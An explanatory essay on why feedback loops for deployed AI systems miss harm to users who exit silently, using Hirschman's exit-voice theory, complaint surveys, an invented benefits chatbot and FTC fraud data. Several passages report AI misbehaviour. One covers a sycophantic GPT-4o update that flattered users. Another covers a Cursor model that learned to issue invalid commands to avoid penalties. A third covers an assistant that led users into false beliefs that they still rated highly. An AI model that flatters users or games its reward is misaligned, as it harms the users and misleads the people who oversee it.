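# Silent exit: how AI systems corrected by user feedback miss harm to people who leave without complaining

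## How user feedback corrects a deployed AI system, and whom it misses

Companies keep changing AI systems after release. Users ask a chatbot for things that nobody tried during testing, and some of its answers are wrong, so developers monitor the system in use and fix the problems they find. The US standards agency NIST regards this monitoring as crucial to wide adoption, because AI systems vary in behaviour and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Much of the evidence comes from users' ratings and complaints, and from records of what they did after reading an answer.

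Silent exit is leaving after a bad experience without telling the provider what went wrong. The economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" to mean leaving a product, an organisation or a relationship, and "voice" to mean trying to change a bad state of affairs by speaking up. A developer who relies on voice learns little from people who exit silently. If those people also speak a different language or need a different kind of help from the people who complain, the developer's repairs will tend to serve the people who complain.

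### The correction loop

The correction loop is the cycle in which a developer collects signals from use, decides what is wrong, changes the system, releases the changed version and collects signals again. Suppose a chatbot tells a man on benefits that he need not report a part-time job, when he must. He may press a thumbs-down button, write to the support desk, rephrase his question, close the window, or follow the advice. Some of these acts leave an entry in a log. An employee reads a sample of the entries, or a program sorts and counts them, and somebody decides which ones point to a fault worth fixing. The developer may then change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), or a policy, for example by sending all questions about earnings to a human adviser.

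OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a feedback loop that involved people at several points. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company tried it on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. The update proved sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Within days the company changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier version. People had reviewed the feedback before launch, but they had taken users' approval as a sign that the model was serving those users well.

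Other feedback loops use software to interpret what users do. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one built at Amazon for the voice assistant Alexa that could run every week. A program flagged requests after which the user seemed dissatisfied, then looked for cases where the same user had rephrased the request and got a good response. It treated the interpretation that worked the second time as the correct one for the first attempt, and learned from many such pairs how to relabel failures. Across 2,000 requests, the updated system interpreted 367 better than the old one and 196 worse, with nearly all the rest tied. The program could still flag the request of someone who gave up after one failure, but it had to infer what that person wanted from other people's second attempts. It also concentrated on repeated failures affecting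 the general user population, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases are harder to learn from. Such a loop is less likely to correct a fault that mostly affects a small group, even when the group's members leave evidence of it in the log.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes an even faster loop at the coding tool Cursor, where engineers turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model's weights, test the result and release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the engineers discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Those examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures, which they could do because they still had the commands. When a user leaves without complaining,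 the developer may have no comparable data to add back.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a survey answer. It is fairly easy to interpret, but users have to know the channel exists and take the trouble to use it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*, and 78 reported having used none of the interface's feedback features. The most common reason, given by 34.6% of them, was not knowing about the option. The respondents were mostly young early adopters, many with experience of AI tools, who would probably notice a feedback button more readily than most people.

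Implicit feedback is user behaviour that a developer reads as a judgment. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who receives a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, which implies that the first plot was inadequate. The Alexa researchers list interrupting a response, abandoning a conversation, and starting the next request with "no" or "I said". Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code. Users don't have to report anything, but developers can misread their behaviour. A person who closes the window after one answer may have found it useless or may have got what they needed.

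When users say nothing, a developer loses information that can help a model repair its answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which two language models revised faulty answers, once with a user's remark about the fault and once without. On answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, the larger model repaired 86.3% of the faults without the remark and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model repaired 42.7% and 77.9%. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, the remark raised the larger model's repair rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. These real-conversation figures are rough because the automated scoring agreed only weakly with human annotators.

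They also had a stronger model compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. In the real conversations, it rated the repaired answer better 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Automated review can therefore catch many faults that nobody reported, but it is a poor substitute for user feedback on some of the faults where that feedback mattered most.

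### Three kinds of silence

A user who gives no feedback may be satisfied, may be dissatisfied but have decided to say nothing, or may have been harmed without knowing it. The man with the part-time job does not know he was harmed until the benefits office demands its money back, and even then he may not connect the demand with a chat he had months before.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper in the sociology of law, divides the path from injury to complaint into naming (recognising that one has been harmed), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). In its example, a shipyard worker with asbestosis takes it for granted that ten years of installing insulation will leave him short of breath, so he has an injury but no grievance. According to the paper, most potential complaints are lost at these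 early stages, well before anyone reaches a formal institution.

They also explain why it is hard to study harm that people are unaware of. A researcher has to distinguish workers who are sick without knowing it from healthy workers, and asking about symptoms may change what both groups perceive. Sometimes researchers can use documents instead. For example, an inspector could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts. Chatbot advice can be checked in the same way if a transcript survives and someone who knows the rules can review it.

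Users who don't know they have been harmed may even give the system good ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumb up or down. Thumbs-up were more common than in rated interactions overall when the transcript showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. They were much less common than average when users had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, and those users often expressed regret in the transcript. Sharma and colleagues infer that users can adopt distorted beliefs without noticing. The comparison probably overstates how pleased such users are in general, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks, and grateful people are likely to press thumbs-up. It still shows that a good rating can accompany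 harm. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's interface did not let people change feedback once they had submitted it, so a user who later learned the truth could not correct an earlier rating.

### Leaving, and being unable to leave

Churn is the share of users who stop using a product in a given period, for any reason. It includes people who found a better product or no longer need one, as well as those who left because of a bad answer. When an account stops being used, the developer knows that the user has left but usually not why.

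Some people affected by an AI system cannot leave it. If a public agency uses one to decide who receives a benefit, a rejected claimant cannot take her claim to a rival agency. She may never see the system, and she cannot use feedback buttons because, as Cooper and Zafiroglu point out about ChatGPT, only people who use the product can rate it. Her dissatisfaction does not cause churn, and unless she appeals or complains, it may leave no trace. A steady number of claimants therefore does not show how well the system treats them.

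Advice tools fall in between. A person can stop using a benefits chatbot but remains subject to the benefit rules, and someone who missed a deadline because of its advice still faces the consequences after they leave.

### Missing not at random

Statisticians classify gaps like these by what the chance of a response depends on. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), which deals with users' ratings of items, uses Roderick Little and Donald Rubin's classification. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a response does not depend on the data at all, and missing at random when it depends only on values the analyst has observed. Data are missing not at random when the chance of seeing a rating depends on what the unseen rating would have been.

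Customer ratings are a standard case of feedback that only some people give. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, write Y for the rating a customer would give and R = 1 if the customer gives it. The company cannot estimate P(R = 1 | Y), the probability of responding for each possible rating, because it never sees the ratings that people withheld. The bias can run in more than one direction. Chen and colleagues note that in online product reviews, people with extreme opinions at either end are the most likely to write.

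What the company can still work out, without further assumptions, is a range. On a scale from 1 to M, the lowest possible average arises if every silent customer would have given a 1, and the highest if every one would have given an M:

lowest = P(R = 1) × (average observed rating) + P(R = 0) × 1

highest = P(R = 1) × (average observed rating) + P(R = 0) × M

If a tenth of customers respond on a five-point scale and their average rating is 4.5, the average for all customers could be anywhere from 1.35 to 4.95. Collecting more ratings at the same response rate would not narrow that range, because its width depends only on the scale and the share of customers who stay silent.

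### An invented deployment

The following invented example allows a comparison of methods for finding hidden harm. A benefits-advice assistant has 100,000 users. Group A has 90,000 members, and group B has 10,000 members, who write to the assistant in a second language. Wrong advice harms 2% of group A and 12% of group B. Complaint propensity, the probability that a harmed user reports the harm, is 5% in group A and 1% in group B. Only harmed users complain, and each complains at most once. During the period considered, 40% of harmed users leave, compared with 20% of everyone else.

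| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmed users | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Complaints | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Complaints per user | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Harmed users who do not complain | 1,710 | 1,188 | 2,898 |
| Harmed users who leave without complaining | 684 | 475 | 1,159 |

The assistant harms members of group B six times as often as members of group A, but complaints per user are 0.10% in group A and 0.12% in group B. A manager who compares those rates has little reason to think that the groups fare differently. Complaints per user are the harm rate multiplied by the complaint propensity, and group B's propensity is one fifth of group A's, which almost cancels the difference in harm. Raw complaint counts are even more misleading. Group B sends 12 of the 102 complaints, so a team that divided its effort by complaint volume would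 give about 12% of it to a group with 40% of the harmed users.

These complaints are missing not at random, because whether a complaint arrives depends on whether harm occurred, and the two groups also differ in how readily they report harm. Without outside knowledge of how likely people are to complain, one can conclude from group B's 12 complaints only that the assistant harmed at least 0.12% of the group. The complaints are consistent with the true figure of 12% and with any higher figure.

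The figure of 1,159 silent exits assumes that harmed users who complain leave at the same 40% rate as those who do not. This assumption has little effect on the figure because only 102 harmed users complain. The number would be 1,098 if all of them left and 1,200 if they all stayed. The other 1,800 harmed users remain with the assistant, about 1,739 of them without having complained, and in the usage data they look like satisfied customers.

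## Why a dissatisfied user leaves instead of complaining

Hirschman set out the choice between exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organisations and states recover when their performance slips. Economists mostly expected competition to bring about recovery, because customers leave, revenue falls, and managers look for the cause. Hirschman agreed that this could work but thought economists had neglected voice.

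### Two routes to recovery

Exit tells managers that something is wrong without telling them what, whereas a complaint usually comes with a reason.

Hirschman also thought that a firm does best with a mix of alert and inert customers. When quality drops, the alert customers leave, which warns managers and gives them a reason to fix the problem. The firm survives long enough to do so because the inert customers keep spending, which pays for the repair.

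Firms may not notice customers leaving when their competitors' products have the same fault. Each firm loses dissatisfied customers to its rivals and gains theirs, so its sales hold steady. Meanwhile, people keep switching in search of a product without the fault, which nobody makes. The same could happen if several chatbots gave the same wrong advice about part-time earnings.

Complaining takes time, and it may achieve nothing. Hirschman thought its use would depend on people inventing ways to "communicate complaints cheaply and effectively", and a thumbs-down button is one such invention. He also saw that people who can easily leave are less willing to complain, but that their complaints have more force because the firm could lose them.

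In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal customer may be very unhappy but stays for a while in the hope that things will improve, and often speaks up to try to improve them. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, a paper on consumer dissatisfaction, argues that most readers understand loyalty differently than Hirschman did.

### The most demanding customers may leave first

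Hirschman's best-known example is a state school where the teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about education and can afford the fees move their children to private schools. They are also the parents who would have noticed what had gone wrong and pressed the head teacher about it. The parents who remain either care less or can't afford to leave. Because the state pays for the school, losing pupils gives its managers little reason to change. Hirschman suggested that a tight monopoly might even be better in such cases, because the demanding parents would have to stay and argue.

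He had seen something similar on the Nigerian railways, which were losing long-distance freight to lorries even though long distances should have favoured rail. The customers most likely to protest had switched first, so the railway's managers heard fewer complaints. Public money covered the railway's losses, so the managers also felt little pressure from the departures.

Demanding customers leave first only if they have a better alternative, usually at a higher price. When the only alternatives are cheaper and worse, the customers who care most about quality, who are also the firm's best critics, tend to stay longest.

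### A simple decision rule

A rough rule captures much of this argument. A dissatisfied user complains if

chance of a remedy × value of the remedy > effort of complaining

and leaves if

value of the alternative > cost of switching

where the value of the alternative means how much better it is than staying with the faulty product.

Suppose a user thinks a complaint has a 10% chance of bringing a remedy worth 20 to her, and complaining would take effort worth 3. The expected benefit is 2, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't complain. If a rival product is worth 5 more to her than the one she has, and switching would take effort worth 1, she leaves. If switching would take effort worth 10, she stays and says nothing. The developer receives no complaint in either case, although her experience was equally bad in both.

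The rule treats complaining and leaving as separate decisions, but the option to leave changes what a complaint is worth. A user who can gain 4 by switching (5 minus the cost of 1) would give up that gain if she stayed for the remedy. The remedy is then worth only 16 more than her next best option, and a 10% chance of it is worth 1.6. This lower figure makes a difference when complaining is fairly easy:

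| Effort of complaining | Cost of switching | Expected benefit of complaining | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | Leaves silently |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 | Stays silently |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 | Leaves silently |
| 1.8 | 10 | 2.0 | Stays and complains |

If complaining takes an effort of 1.8, the user complains only when she wouldn't benefit from leaving. But this assumes that the provider treats both users alike. If it gives less attention to people who have nowhere else to go, the trapped user's chance of a remedy might fall to 5%. Her expected benefit from complaining would then be 1, which is less than the effort, so she too would keep quiet.

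Real people don't make this calculation exactly. They misjudge their chances, and some complain because they are angry or want to warn others, even when they expect nothing for themselves. The effort also varies, and someone who has to describe a fault in a second language may find it much harder than a native speaker does. The rule applies only to people who know something has gone wrong.

### Silence and neglect

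In *Exit, Voice, and Silence* (1980), Lena Kolarska and Howard Aldrich added silence to exit and voice to describe people who are dissatisfied but neither leave nor complain. About 1,739 harmed users stay with the invented benefits assistant without complaining, and those who know about the harm are silent in this sense.

Caryl Rusbult and colleagues added neglect in a 1982 study of romantic relationships, and other researchers soon applied the idea to work. An employee who responds to a bad job with neglect stays but puts in less effort, cares less about quality and turns up late more often. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot user might be to keep the account but ask only trivial questions, or to stop correcting the chatbot's mistakes. A developer who counts active accounts would miss the change, but might notice it by measuring usage and would then still have to guess the cause.

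*Extending the Hirschman Model* adds avoidance, grudgeholding and retaliation. Avoidance could be hard to detect in a product with many uses, because a person who stops asking it about medicines may still ask about recipes. Retaliation could distort the feedback itself if an angry user gave thumbs-down to good answers.

### Do people complain more to a dominant firm?

Hirschman identified two opposing effects of exit on voice, which left it unclear whether customers complain more or less when one firm dominates a market. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) proposed an answer and tested it with tweets about US airlines.

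In their model, a customer who suffers a lapse in quality can complain at a cost C, and the firm can respond with a concession worth B, such as a payment or a gift. If they dealt with each other only once, the firm would offer nothing, because the concession could not win it any future sales. A customer who might keep coming back is worth paying to retain. The most the firm would offer is

B = δ / (1 − δ(1 − s)) × (price − cost)

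where δ is the weight that the firm and the customer put on the next period relative to this one, and s is the chance of a lapse in each period. The customer complains only if she expects a concession worth at least C.

Suppose that δ is 0.9, s is 0.1 and complaining costs the customer 3. A firm with a margin of 2 per customer in each period would pay up to about 9.5 to keep her, so it can offer her enough to make complaining worthwhile. A firm with a margin of 0.5 would pay at most about 2.4, which is less than complaining costs her, so after a lapse she would have no reason to complain and might leave.

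Firms with fewer competitors usually earn more from each customer, so Gans and colleagues expected customers to complain more in concentrated markets. They did not extend this prediction to a complete monopoly. A monopolist may offer an angry customer nothing, because it knows the customer will have to come back.

For the test, they collected 3.86 million tweets to or about the seven largest US airlines, posted between August 2012 and July 2014. They could match 36% of the tweets to a home city using the sender's profile. For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled, measuring both against what was normal for that airline in that city. They also compared airlines within the same city on the same day, which helped separate an airline's own failures from the effects of bad weather. The main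 dataset had 318,077 combinations of airline, city and day.

People tweeted more when airline service got worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in late and cancelled flights went with a 0.078-standard-deviation increase in tweets, so delays explain only a little of the daily variation. Compared with cities where the airline ran less than 15% of flights, the response was about 85% stronger where it ran 30–50% and more than twice as strong where it ran over half. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), the published version of the study, also found a stronger response for airlines with a large share of flights.

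The tweet counts alone do not show why this happens. An airline that runs most of a city's flights earns more from its customers there, but is also harder for them to avoid. They may complain because they expect the airline to value them, which is the model's assumption, or because they cannot easily leave.

The airlines' replies lend some support to the model. Airlines publicly answered 21.4% of tweets, and they were more likely to answer people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme and people from cities where the airline ran more than 30% of the flights. Gans and colleagues could not see private replies or other kinds of concession, and they call this part of their evidence more speculative.

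Evidence on telephone companies fits either explanation. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, studied complaints about local telephone service in the United States and found considerable support for Hirschman. Gans and colleagues summarise the result as fewer complaints in more competitive markets. The complaints went to the federal regulator, which earns nothing from keeping a customer. People may have complained because they had no good alternative, whether or not they thought their company valued them.

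The airline study measured complaints but did not follow the passengers who left, so it cannot show how many people switched airlines without complaining, or whether their delays were worse than those of the people who tweeted. A late flight is also easier to notice than much of the wrong advice a chatbot gives.

### AI products that people can easily leave

Applying these findings to AI products requires inference. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can often try a rival in another browser tab, without paying anything or closing her account. Complaining is also less likely to help her than it would be with an airline, which can give a passenger a voucher the same day. A chatbot developer may fix the fault months later, in a version she never uses. Because switching is easy and a complaint is unlikely to help her personally, the decision rule predicts that she will leave without complaining.

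Under the airline model, paying customers should complain more than free users, because a company loses more when they leave. A business with a large contract may have a named contact who has a reason to answer its calls. A developer that relied on those calls would learn much more about faults that affect businesses than about faults that affect free users.

Leaving is harder for some users. A chatbot may have stored months of a person's conversations and preferences, or her employer may have built it into software she uses all day. This makes her less likely to leave, but she will complain only if she also thinks it is worth the effort. A developer that made its product harder to leave could therefore lose fewer users without hearing any more about what was wrong.

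As in Hirschman's school example, the users best able to report a fault may be the first to leave. Suppose a cheap legal chatbot sometimes invents court cases, and a more reliable one costs more. Lawyers who check the citations will notice the problem and may switch, while people without legal training are less likely to notice and more likely to stay. The remaining users would be the least able to report the fault, so complaints could fall because those who understood the problem had left.

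Developers can make complaints more likely by making them easier. Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt developed formal models in the late 1980s in which firms want to encourage complaints when they cannot easily observe their own failures. Many AI developers are in this position, since a wrong answer can look just like a right one in a log. But adding a feedback button only reduces the effort of complaining. Users who believe that nobody will act on what they write still expect almost no benefit, so even a small effort may be too much.

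### Services that people cannot leave

Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go could become especially vocal. He argued that a political party's most committed supporters may have no other party to vote for, but they have every reason to press their own party to change.

William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder reached a less hopeful conclusion by modeling a citizen who loses something because of a government policy. The citizen can leave, accept the loss or protest, which has some downside for her, and the government can give way or ignore the protest. When both sides know everything each stands to gain or lose, the government gives way only if it depends on the citizen's support and she has an acceptable way out. A citizen without one expects the government to ignore her, so she doesn't protest.

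A person whose benefits depend on a public agency's AI system seems closer to this trapped citizen than to Hirschman's party member, because the agency does not lose revenue or votes when it treats one claimant badly. Her chance of a remedy depends on whether somebody else, such as a court or an elected official, can force the agency to respond. If claimants have an effective right of appeal, they may complain a great deal even though they cannot leave. If they have no such right, the agency could receive few complaints about a system that harms many people.

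### When attached users protested: GPT-4o

In August 2025, many ChatGPT users complained loudly and got much of what they wanted. On 7 August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and made it the default model in place of GPT-4o. A day later, the company said it would let paying users choose GPT-4o again (Roth, *ChatGPT is bringing back 4o as an option because people missed it*, The Verge, 2025). One Reddit user called GPT-4.5, another earlier model, "my only friend". Complaints about GPT-5's tone and performance quickly filled a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *'We Hear You': OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). GPT-4o was back in ChatGPT by 13 August (*OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, SiliconANGLE, 2025).

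These users had unusually good reasons to speak up. They knew exactly what they had lost and cared deeply about it. Switching to a rival's chatbot would not get GPT-4o back, but OpenAI could restore it by reversing a decision it had just made. Posting on Reddit took little effort, and Altman was there to read the replies. Some also cancelled their subscriptions, which would have strengthened the complaints if Hirschman was right about the threat of exit.

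Storyboard18's *'We hear you': Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers* (2025) reported that both free and paying users had complained, but OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to subscribers. The airline model would predict this, since subscribers bring in more revenue, but the cost of running an extra model for everyone could also explain it.

The protest was a poor guide to what most users wanted. Storyboard18 reported that more than 700 million people had access to GPT-5, and a crowded Reddit thread could represent a tiny share of them. Altman said OpenAI would watch how much people used the older models when deciding how long to keep them.

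The complaints also came from people who missed GPT-4o, and people it had harmed had much less reason to join in. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* noted that OpenAI had said GPT-5 was less sycophantic. A user GPT-4o had flattered into a bad decision might have preferred the change. But if she had already stopped using ChatGPT, or had never connected the decision with its advice, she was unlikely to argue on Reddit against bringing the old model back.

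## Who complains and who stays silent

Surveys have found that the share of unhappy customers who complain ranges from under 4% to over 70%. The rate depends on what went wrong, what the product cost, who could receive the complaint and who had been harmed. A developer therefore can't work out how many users it has harmed by multiplying its complaints by a fixed number, such as one based on business writers' common claim that only about 4% of unhappy customers complain.

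### Where the 4% figure comes from

Plumbing & Mechanical's *Four customer service truths that can make or break you* makes the typical claim that for every complaint there are 26 silent, dissatisfied customers, so only 4% of people with a grievance raise it with anyone at the company. The 4% is one in 27, or 3.7%, rounded up. The article credits TARP (Technical Assistance Research Programs), a Washington research company that studied complaints for the US government in the 1970s. *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, a fact sheet from the US Office of Consumer Affairs, also credits TARP, but it says that another 26 consumers have problems for every complaint "to headquarters". The popular version drops the word "headquarters", so it counts people who complained to a shop assistant or a local branch as silent.

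TARP's own national survey found that most people with a serious problem did complain. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) reports that interviewers visited 2,513 households in 1976 and asked about the most serious problem each had had with a product or service in the past year. TARP published the results in *Consumer Complaint Handling in America* (Goodman, Grainer and Megna, 1979). Of the households with a problem, 69% had complained at least once about the worst one, according to findings reprinted in Financial History (2024).

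Customer Care Measurement & Consulting later repeated the core questions in a series called the National Customer Rage Study. Its *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020) reports that, in an online panel of 1,026 people, 72% of households with a problem had complained about their most serious one. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, since the first was done in people's homes and the second online, and the share of households reporting any problem rose from 32% to 66% between them. But the complaint rates in both are far above 4%.

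Both surveys probably overstate how often people complain about ordinary faults. They cover the worst problem of the year, the one most worth complaining about, and people may remember a problem better because they complained about it.

John Goodman, who co-wrote the TARP report, later gave figures that largely explain the discrepancy. In *Quantifying Service Impact in Multiple Countries*, Goodman and Hatanaka say as few as 10% of people who have a problem with cheap packaged goods complain at all, and under 4% contact the manufacturer. They also surveyed customers of a Japanese utility, a US financial company and a Bolivian mobile network, and found only 22–41% had complained even once about their most serious problem. People said they didn't complain because they thought it would do no good, found it too much trouble or feared conflict. At least 15% of the customers invited to these surveys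 replied, and people who answer surveys may be more willing to complain than people who don't.

*Recovering and Learning from Service Failure* also gives a low figure for the share of dissatisfied customers who complain, 5–10%, and says that most of the others silently switch or criticise the firm to other people. A company's head office could see numbers this low even if many customers had complained to its staff. Figures from Goodman in GlobalSpec's *Customer Service Training* suggest that few complaints travel upwards, with about half going to front-line staff and only 1–5% of customers taking theirs to a manager or head office.

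### Severity, price and obvious faults

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) covers more ordinary problems. Interviewers telephoned 2,419 households in 34 US cities in 1975 and asked about 34 kinds of purchase. People had complained to the seller or an outside body about 42% of the problems they noticed, excluding those that were only about price. The rate ranged from 14% for cosmetics to 72% for dentures and hearing aids, although the 72% is based on only 32 problems. The rate was 58% when the purchase and the problem were both of a kind that is usually expensive, and 32% when both were of a kind that is usually cheap.

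Goodman also gave CRMXchange rough figures for how complaints rise with severity. Perhaps 2% of buyers would complain about a torn cereal packet, 20–30% about cereal that tasted slightly off, and over half about insects in the box.

The complaint rates fit together once it is clear what each one counts:

| Problem | Complaint counted | Share complaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household's worst problem of the year, 2020 | At least one | 72% | Customer Care Measurement & Consulting |
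| Household's worst problem of the year, 1976 | At least one | 69% | Financial History |
| Any problem with a purchase except price alone, 1975 | To the seller or an outside body | 42% | Best and Andreasen |
| Customer's worst problem with one company | At least one | 22–41% | Goodman and Hatanaka |
| Problem with cheap packaged goods | At least one | As low as 10% | Goodman and Hatanaka |
| Problem with cheap packaged goods | To the manufacturer | Under 4% | Goodman and Hatanaka |

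People also complained more when a fault was obvious. Among the problems that households mentioned without prompting, Best and Andreasen found that people had complained about 66% of those nobody could dispute, such as a broken or undelivered item, and 42% of those that called for judgment, such as poor workmanship. Households were also reluctant to complain about professionals, perhaps because they felt they should defer to doctors and lawyers. They complained about 66% of problems with appliance repairs but only 33% of problems with medical and dental care and 29% of problems with legal services.

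These patterns affect which problems a company hears about, as well as how many. In *Consumer Complaints and Business Response* (Andreasen and Best, 1976), an earlier paper on the same survey, faults in the design of a product or service made up 11.6% of all problems but only 6.4% of those that people raised with businesses. Andreasen and Best thought that customers saw no personal benefit in reporting a bad design because they could buy another brand next time. In addition, 28% of the people who complained made 53% of the complaints.

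Most silent customers in this survey had not left. Including price problems, households did nothing about 60% of the problems they noticed, and responded to 6% only by changing brand or supplier or by avoiding that kind of purchase.

Wrong advice from a chatbot has several of the features that were associated with not complaining. The product is often free, the mistake takes judgment or outside knowledge to spot, and the answer may sound like a professional's. But the damage can be large, and a woman who loses a month's benefits and knows that the chatbot caused it may be quite likely to complain.

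A multiplier can give nearly the right total and still misstate who was harmed. Suppose the manager of the invented benefits assistant believes the popular claim and multiplies the 102 complaints by 27. The result is 2,754 harmed users, which happens to be close to the true 3,000. But the same calculation gives 2,430 in group A, where the assistant harmed 1,800, and 324 in group B, where it harmed 1,200.

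### Fraud victims who did not complain

Complaint records alone cannot show whether a group was rarely harmed or rarely complains, as in the invented deployment. Surveys that ask people about their problems have the same limitation if some groups are less likely to recognise a problem. Best and Andreasen found that the poorest households reported problems with 15.8% of their purchases and the richest with 21.6%. They thought it very unlikely that poorer people were buying better goods, and suggested that poorer people expected shoddy products or felt powerless to object.

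*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) avoids this problem by using lists of victims. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found nine completed legal cases in which the agency had both the company's customer records and complaints about the company. The complaints came from Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports from government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus. Raval did not know each victim's race or income, so he used census figures for their zip codes.

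The number of complaints per 1,000 victims varied widely between cases. In the largest case, more than 12 million people lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and there were 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. In a case called MoneyNow, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each on a business opportunity, and the rate was much higher but still only about 144 per 1,000.

A case called Platinum shows why the victim lists matter. The company had taken money from people who applied for payday loans. Residents of mostly Black zip codes were victims at 2.85 times the national average rate but complained at only 1.42 times the average, so they sent about half as many complaints per victim as the country as a whole. An official who saw only the complaints might have thought these areas especially vocal.

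Raval then estimated how each feature of an area affects its complaint rate and its victim rate, while allowing for income, education, age, household size, unemployment and how urban the area was. If βC is a feature's effect on the logarithm of the complaint rate and βV is its effect on the logarithm of the victim rate, a change in that feature multiplies complaints per victim by

exp((βC − βV) × change in the feature)

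Complaints per victim are 61% lower in an area where everyone is Black than in one with no Black residents, and 38% lower in an area where half the residents are Black. They are 43% lower in an area where everyone is Hispanic than in one with no Hispanic residents. Doubling an area's median income raises complaints per victim by 31%.

The result for Black areas is fairly consistent. In eight of the nine cases, Raval estimated a fall of 49% to 88%, and in the ninth a fall of 18% that could be due to chance. For Hispanic areas, seven cases showed a fall and two a rise, with wide margins of error. In *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, Grosz and Raval (2024) summarise the later, published version of the study as finding that victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as those in heavily white areas.

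These differences are between places, so they do not show that a Black victim is less likely to complain than a white victim who lives next door. The data also leave out anyone who complained only to the company.

### High complaint rates in the same communities

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders and other financial companies, found what may look like the opposite result. Its report *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) matched complaints from 2018 to 2020 to census tracts, which are smaller than most zip codes. Complaints per resident were highest in the tracts with the largest share of Black residents. Lower-income tracts also had higher rates of complaints about credit reports and debt collection.

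The CFPB counted complaints per resident, while Raval counted complaints per victim. As with the benefits assistant, a high rate of harm can offset a low rate of complaint among victims. A community with enough victims can therefore send more complaints than average even though each victim is less likely to complain, as the mostly Black areas in the Platinum case did. The CFPB had no list of people harmed by lenders or credit bureaus, and it did not test what caused the differences.

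Its figures also depend on who uses which product. Residents of the tracts with the largest white share complained about new loans at more than twice the rate of residents of the tracts with the largest Black share. People who are behind on a debt have more reason to complain about debt collectors, and people taking out a mortgage have more reason to complain about mortgage applications. We cannot tell whether either community was quicker to complain without knowing how many people in each tract had each product.

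### Raval's weights

If victims in some areas are less likely to complain, each complaint from those areas stands for more victims. Raval turned his estimates into weights on that principle. An area's weight is the number of victims per complaint that its demographics predict,

weight = exp(sum over all features of (βV − βC) × feature)

which he then divided by the weight of the median zip code, so that a typical area has a weight of 1. Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19. The median for mostly Black zip codes is 1.97, so a complaint from one of them counts for about twice as much as a complaint from a typical area.

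He applied the weights to all fraud complaints in Consumer Sentinel from 2015. Before weighting, the complaint rate was 30–40% higher in areas where nearly everyone was Black than in areas with no Black residents. After weighting, the implied rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high in the nearly all-Black areas as in those with no Black residents. Areas where nearly everyone was Hispanic had about half the complaint rate of areas with no Hispanic residents, but after weighting, their implied victimisation rate was about 10% higher.

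Raval points out that these estimates agree with surveys in which members of minority groups report more fraud. But the calculation assumes that people decide whether to complain about all kinds of fraud much as they did in nine particular cases, even though complaints per victim varied about 400-fold among those nine. The weights use the relative differences between areas, which were much steadier than the overall rates. An area that sent no complaints still counts as zero, whatever its weight.

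### Information or trust?

Victims may keep quiet because they don't know they have been cheated, don't know where to report it, or see no point in reporting it.

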